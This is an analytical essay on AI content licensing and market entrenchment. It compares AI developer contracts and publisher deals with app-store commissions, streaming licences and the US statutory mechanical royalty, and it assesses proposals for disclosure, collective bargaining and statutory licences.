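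Suppose a company signs a three-year contract to pay $10 million a year for work that would cost $12.5 million a year at Anthropic's normal price. After one year, a rival offers to do the same work for $5 million a year.

| What the company does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract, moves to the rival | $12.5m | $5m | $5m | $22.5m |
| Contract, stays | $10m | $10m | $10m | $30m |
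| Contract, moves anyway | $10m | $15m | $15m | $40m |

Because the company owes Anthropic the $10 million either way, it would stay even though the rival charges half as much. If prices did not fall, the contract would save the company $7.5 million over the three years. The company therefore gets the discount in exchange for accepting a switching cost that the technology does not impose.

These commitments were still small in mid-2026. Customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, slightly less than it earned in the second quarter. Anthropic has much more reason than its customers to want longer contracts, because its own obligations to cloud companies run for up to a decade.

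## Which AI arrangements are likely to become entrenched

Some AI terms would be much harder to change later than others, and the obstacles that slowed reform in the four older cases help to identify which. A customer with a multi-year Anthropic contract can move its work to another supplier when the contract ends, but a newspaper whose articles were used to train a model in 2020 has no end date to wait for.

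In the table, "likely" means that the term will probably still be usual at the end of 2036, even though the original reasons for it have gone and somebody has seriously tried to change it. The judgements rest on four old cases and about three years of AI deals, so they are informed guesses.

| Arrangement | Entrenched by 2036? | Main mechanism | What would show the judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
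| Unpaid collection with an opt-out | Likely | Developers already hold the text, and most owners cannot sue or bargain | An appeals court rejects fair use for training, or a large market makes developers pay |
| Secret terms | Likely | Both parties to a deal gain from secrecy, and outsiders cannot compare prices | A large market makes companies publish what they pay |
| Payouts that the platform sets | Likely where the payer also runs search | Publishers cannot afford to leave or check the count | A regulator opens Google's formula to audit |
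| Bans on training rivals on a model's answers | Likely | The leading developers use similar wording | A court refuses to enforce a ban, or a developer drops it to win customers |
| Marketplace take rates | Uncertain | No rate has become customary | Several marketplaces adopt one rate, or competition pushes rates down to cost |
| Assistant placement | Uncertain | Users keep defaults, but phone makers can choose suppliers | Google signs long default contracts for Gemini, or phone makers change assistants often |
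| Lump sums for large owners | Unlikely | Contracts expire, and training needs an archive only once | News Corp and OpenAI renew for another fixed sum in 2029, and others follow |
| Models for approved customers only | Unlikely | Withholding a model costs sales, and rivals catch up | Developers keep approval lists for abilities that anyone can buy elsewhere |

Developers may keep collecting training data without owners' permission even after they have to start paying for it. Several governments and researchers want developers to pay, but most of their plans would still let developers collect the data without asking.

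Secrecy is likely to last because the people it harms do not sign the deals. Price (2026) reports in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* that OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers and that most such agreements are confidential. Outsiders generally cannot tell whether these contracts include most-favoured-nation clauses. If they do, changing one publisher's terms could be as awkward as it is in streaming.

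Lump sums seem less likely to last, although Meta's 2026 deal with News Corp shows that large content owners can still get them. By 2029 OpenAI will have had five years' use of News Corp's archive and will mainly need new reporting. Paying for that reporting by use is a natural alternative to a lump sum.

The marketplaces have no standard rate like the 30 per cent that Apple copied, because they charge in different ways and some keep their share secret. A publisher can also list the same article on several of them, much as a game developer can sell through both Steam and Epic.

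Placement terms are harder to predict. Apple can replace the model behind Siri more easily than a Microsoft 365 subscriber can replace Copilot, so a model supplier's terms may remain negotiable even after customers' terms become entrenched.

A safety restriction that stays in place because the danger persists is not entrenched. It would become entrenched if a developer still chose who could buy a model after equally capable models had gone on general sale.

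### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Apple set its commission in a store that it alone controlled, whereas many companies are setting AI terms while the law is still undecided. An American appeals court could rule that training requires permission, which would make every price based on the opposite assumption out of date.

But slow courts can also help a practice become entrenched. The law professor Kristelia García points out that Google's legal fight over scanning books lasted a decade. By the time a court rules, others may depend on the practice, as Mozilla depended on Google's payments.

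AI models need replacing far more often than keyboards did, so owners get repeated chances to renegotiate. Christian Peukert, who researches digital markets, ran a large field experiment on personalised news recommendations. Without new data on what each reader had clicked, personalisation stopped increasing clicks within a day and a half. Text for general training loses value much more slowly than this data on reading habits, but an AI service that answers questions about today's news has to keep buying or copying new text.

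Short contracts provide further chances, though Spotify's two-year licences kept the same formula at each renewal.

AI developers also have more sources of data than app developers have ways to reach iPhone owners. Abbott and Marar (2026), in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, argue that access to data does not currently keep new companies out, because open and commercial data markets are thriving. If they are right, one publisher's exclusive deal cannot shut other developers out of the market. The abundance of data also weakens publishers' bargaining position, because a developer can more easily do without any one of them.

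Few companies supply leading models. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* identifies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders and cites an estimate that payments for model access tripled in a year to over $37 billion in 2025. But businesses can often switch between them, and open-weight models limit what all three can charge.

AI may also change the market before any norm is established. Jonathan Woahn, co-founder of Cashmere, which helps publishers earn money from AI use of their content, notes that streaming listeners still hear the original recording. An AI service combines facts from many articles into a new answer, so a payment rule based on copies or visits may not suit it well.

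Some old terms may carry over into AI. Universities that subscribe to journals from the academic publisher Wiley can use their subscriptions inside the AI search service Perplexity. The price and the contract with Wiley stay the same, so a payment model from library publishing now applies to AI without anyone negotiating a new one.

### Woahn's timeline

Despite that difference, Woahn thinks music and online video are good guides to what will happen in publishing. He divides each transition into seven stages, five of which appear here.

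| Stage | Music | Online video | AI and publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new service changes demand | 1999, Napster | 2005, YouTube | 2022, ChatGPT |
| A few large owners sign custom deals | 2003 | 2006–2008 | 2023–2025 |
| Companies build tracking and billing systems | 2003–2008 | 2007 | 2024–2026 |
| Lasting sources of income appear | 2008–2015 | 2010–2018 | Not yet |
| Norms settle | About 2019 | About 2018–2020 | Not yet |

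By this count, music norms took about 20 years to settle and online video norms 13 to 15. If AI kept the same pace, its norms would settle between 2035 and 2042. Woahn expects AI to move faster, and told a reader he doubted the process would take 10 to 15 years.

The timeline supports Woahn's claim that publishers can still influence the terms, but it may lead them to overestimate how much time they have. Woahn dates the end of the music transition to when streaming had become normal and the industry's revenue had passed its old peak. The payment formula settled much earlier. Sony's 2011 contract with Spotify already paid Sony by its share of streams, and Apple's 30 per cent commission dates from the day its store opened. The lasting terms for AI may therefore appear during the stage of custom deals and billing systems, which Woahn places between 2023 and 2026.

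He also has a commercial interest in persuading publishers to act now, because Cashmere would gain from a market that adopted the norms he recommends, which include payment for each use, credit for sources and reports on usage. His dates are easy to check, but his optimism is more open to question. One reader replied that Spotify and YouTube had brought artists mixed financial results while entrenching monopolies.

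Company size is another argument for the comparison. Peukert expects licensing to concentrate both sides of the market, because only large developers can afford many contracts and only large rights owners can negotiate them. Once a developer has better data and more users, each advantage increases the other, as in Arthur's model.

Large developers may even gain from paying for licences they don't legally need. In ProMarket's *AI Content Licensing*, a collection of essays on competition, the law professors Mark Lemley and Jacob Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence". Suppose licences cost every developer $100 million a year. That would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 50 per cent for one that takes in $200 million. If buying licences became normal, or courts came to expect it, the smaller company would suffer far more.

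Publishers may also weaken their own position by signing. Courtney Radsch argues in a piece for Brookings that publishers who charge only for retrieval give away the earlier use of their work in training, and that those who accept such deals as final may give up larger claims that courts have not yet decided.

### Short terms, disclosure and joint bargaining

The simplest way to keep a term open to renegotiation is to have it expire, as Google's default contracts must after one year. But the streaming licences suggest that expiry does little when both sides have built their systems around the old formula, or when one party depends on the contract too much to let it lapse.

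Disclosure would let owners compare offers and regulators see what is happening. Britain has moved slowly on it. In a petition titled *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It drew 10,463 signatures, about a tenth of the number needed for Parliament to consider a debate. The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a wider review.

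Publishing prices has its own risk, because a published price is easier to copy. App stores could all point to 30 per cent, but nobody could copy the 36 per cent that Google paid Apple while it was secret. Disclosing how a payment is calculated and how often a developer uses a work would help owners without giving the market a single number to settle on.

Danish publishers have gone furthest with joint bargaining. Nearly the whole Danish news industry has negotiated through one organisation, the DPCMO, since 2021. According to the Reuters Institute, it has interim agreements with Google, Bing and several smaller search engines over the extracts they show. Because the publishers stayed together, they avoided the loss of search traffic that led Axel Springer in Germany to let Google show its extracts for free.

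Collective bargaining has not made the AI companies pay Danish publishers. The DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but refuse to pay for it. Several companies declined voluntary mediation or arbitration, and no Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI. In February 2026 the DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. Denmark is a small market, so a developer loses little by waiting, and collective bargaining might work better across the European Union.

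### Statutory and compulsory licences

A law could instead let every developer train on copyrighted web material at a regulated price. Peukert proposes a statutory licence of this kind, with higher fees for larger companies. A public body would review the fees periodically, and collecting societies would pass the money to large and small copyright owners. Peukert discloses that he belongs to two such societies, VG WORT and GEMA, and that Google is among the organisations that have supported his research with money or data.

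García's proposal interferes less with private deals. An owner could license its work exclusively to one developer for about six months. After that, any other developer could use the work at a statutory rate, which lawmakers would deliberately make less attractive than a fair private price. Lawyers call such a rule a penalty default because people negotiate to avoid it. The rule would not apply to owners who don't grant exclusive licenses.

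The proposal would probably apply to few of the deals that prompted it. García describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit and News Corp as exclusive, but Reddit has also licensed its posts to Google, and News Corp has signed with Meta. Her rule would prevent exclusive deals from spreading but would do little for a small company that cannot afford a license.

Several governments are considering something broader:

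- **India's** proposed blanket licence is still not law. Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* reports that Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented from the committee and preferred an exception with an opt-out. A Delhi case by the news agency ANI against OpenAI has awaited judgment since March.
- **The European Commission** is consulting on how to pay creators more while making copyrighted material easier for AI developers to use. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026), from a European think tank, observes that these aims conflict and suggests a collective payment tied to training. The French developer Mistral has itself called for a content levy.
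- **Australia** ruled out a data-mining exception in October 2025, but Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported in September that ministers were considering ways to let developers train on local content. In December a parliamentary committee backed payment for creators, according to Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*.

Rights holders have objected strongly to the Australian plans. In a joint letter published by the News/Media Alliance (2026), they say developers might receive legal protection in return for paying into a fund or signing a set number of deals. They warn that this would reduce what owners can negotiate and destroy the growing market for voluntary licences. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) makes a similar complaint about statutory licences, licensing quotas and extended collective licences, which also cover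 owners who never joined the collective.

Law professor Robert Merges made a more general objection in the Cato Institute's *Compulsory licensing vs three golden oldies*, written when music was moving online. A statutory price saves buyers the trouble of finding and paying each owner, but both sides then spend money influencing whoever sets it. He expected private negotiation to be cheaper and more flexible in the long run. Matthew Sag's essay in the ProMarket collection suggests why that may not hold for AI training, since private deals can reach only large owners and most of the web belongs to small ones.

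### The two-cent royalty

The United States has had a licence of this kind for more than a century. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls used in player pianos were not copies of the songs they played, so their makers owed songwriters nothing. *Statement of Marybeth Peters* (Peters, 2005), testimony by the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, describes how Congress responded in 1909. Congress gave songwriters a right to payment for mechanical copies, including records, but feared that someone might monopolise the music. It therefore let anyone make copies of a song for two cents each once the song's owner had authorised a first one.

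The price paid to songwriters stayed at two cents until 1 January 1978. US consumer prices rose about sixfold between 1913 and 1977, so keeping pace would have taken about 12 cents, which songwriters did not receive until 2023.

| Period | Statutory royalty per song |
|---|---|
| 1909–1977 | 2 cents |
| 1978 | 2.75 cents |
| 1981 | 4 cents |
| 1986 | 5 cents |
| 2006–2022 | 9.1 cents |
| 2023 | 12 cents |
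| 2026 | 13.1 cents |

Record companies hardly ever used the licence, according to Peters, but its price limited what they paid in private deals, because a company that could always copy a song for two cents had no reason to pay three. This supports the Australian rights holders' fear that a low statutory fee would also lower the fees in voluntary AI licences.

The royalty also gained unexpected defenders. In 1961 the head of the Copyright Office proposed ending the licence a year after a planned new copyright law took effect. Music publishers and composers objected, although the licence capped their pay, because they had grown used to it and feared disruption.

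When Congress finally raised the rate, record companies took back much of the increase. They began adding a clause to recording contracts that paid performers who wrote their own songs only 75 per cent of the statutory rate. In 1978 that came to 2.06 cents, almost exactly the old rate. Apple's 27 per cent commission on linked purchases was similarly close to its old 30 per cent.

By the four conditions, the two-cent royalty was entrenched. It did make songs widely available to record, and Peters thought the system had worked well enough until the 1990s. But because the price was written into law, it was harder to change than Apple's commission, which the company could have cut at any time.

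### Does periodic review solve the problem?

Supporters of statutory licences reply that Congress's mistake in 1909 was to fix a price without a way to revise it. The new copyright law gave an independent body the job of revising the rate, which soon rose. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Mechanical License Royalty Rates* lists a rise to 4 cents in 1981, double the rate that had lasted 68 years, and several more rises over the next five years. Peukert and García both include periodic adjustment in their AI proposals.

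The later record is less encouraging. The law now requires the Copyright Royalty Board to hold a new proceeding every fifth year (Copyright Royalty Board, 2025). Yet proceedings that began in 2006, 2011 and 2016 all left the rate for records and downloads at 9.1 cents. Publishers and record companies said that they had spent tens of millions of dollars arguing over the rate from 2006 to 2008, and the judges then kept the existing one. After that, they found it cheaper to agree on no change.

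They proposed the same rate again for 2023 to 2027. George Johnson, who represented himself, was the only participant in the proceeding to object. In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2022), the judges rejected the deal. They found 16 years at one rate unreasonable and calculated that inflation alone would have raised it to about 12 cents.

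They were also troubled by who had negotiated it. The three major record companies belong to the same corporate groups as the largest music publishers, so the buyers and many of the sellers had the same owners. The parties had also signed a side agreement, in which songwriters had no part, that waived some late fees. Their first request for approval left out its details.

The parties then proposed a new rate of 12 cents, which the Copyright Royalty Board (2022) adopted in December, effective January 2023. Annual inflation adjustments raised it to 13.1 cents in 2026, according to Hypebot's *New 2026 US mechanical royalty rates set*. In July 2026 the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) published a proposed settlement that would continue the present rules from 2028 to 2032. The Songwriters Guild of America's *Phonorecords V Subpart B Comments of SGA and WC* objects that the settlement's wording would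 restart the calculation from 12 cents, cutting the current rate by about 8 per cent.

Rate reviews also tend to start from the existing rate. Castle, in *2 is the loneliest number*, argues that every American rate since 1909 derives from the original two cents, because Congress raised that rate in the 1970s without considering what a song was worth. The first fee in an AI licence could shape later fees in the same way, even if a board reviewed it often.

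An AI licence could avoid some of these failures. India's committee proposed that developers pay a share of their revenue, so payments would rise automatically with prices. A percentage can still become outdated, as happened in the app stores, if developers come to earn most of their money from something that depends little on the licensed work. The law could also require the parties to disclose side agreements and give small owners seats in the negotiation, so that a fair result would not depend on one persistent songwriter.

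The timetable may be the hardest part to fix. Cloudflare replaced payment by page with payment by use in about a year, so a board that reviews its rules every five years could spend most of each cycle enforcing a rule that no longer fits the market. More frequent reviews would keep up better, but each one costs money, and the large companies that can best afford to take part would have the most influence over the result.
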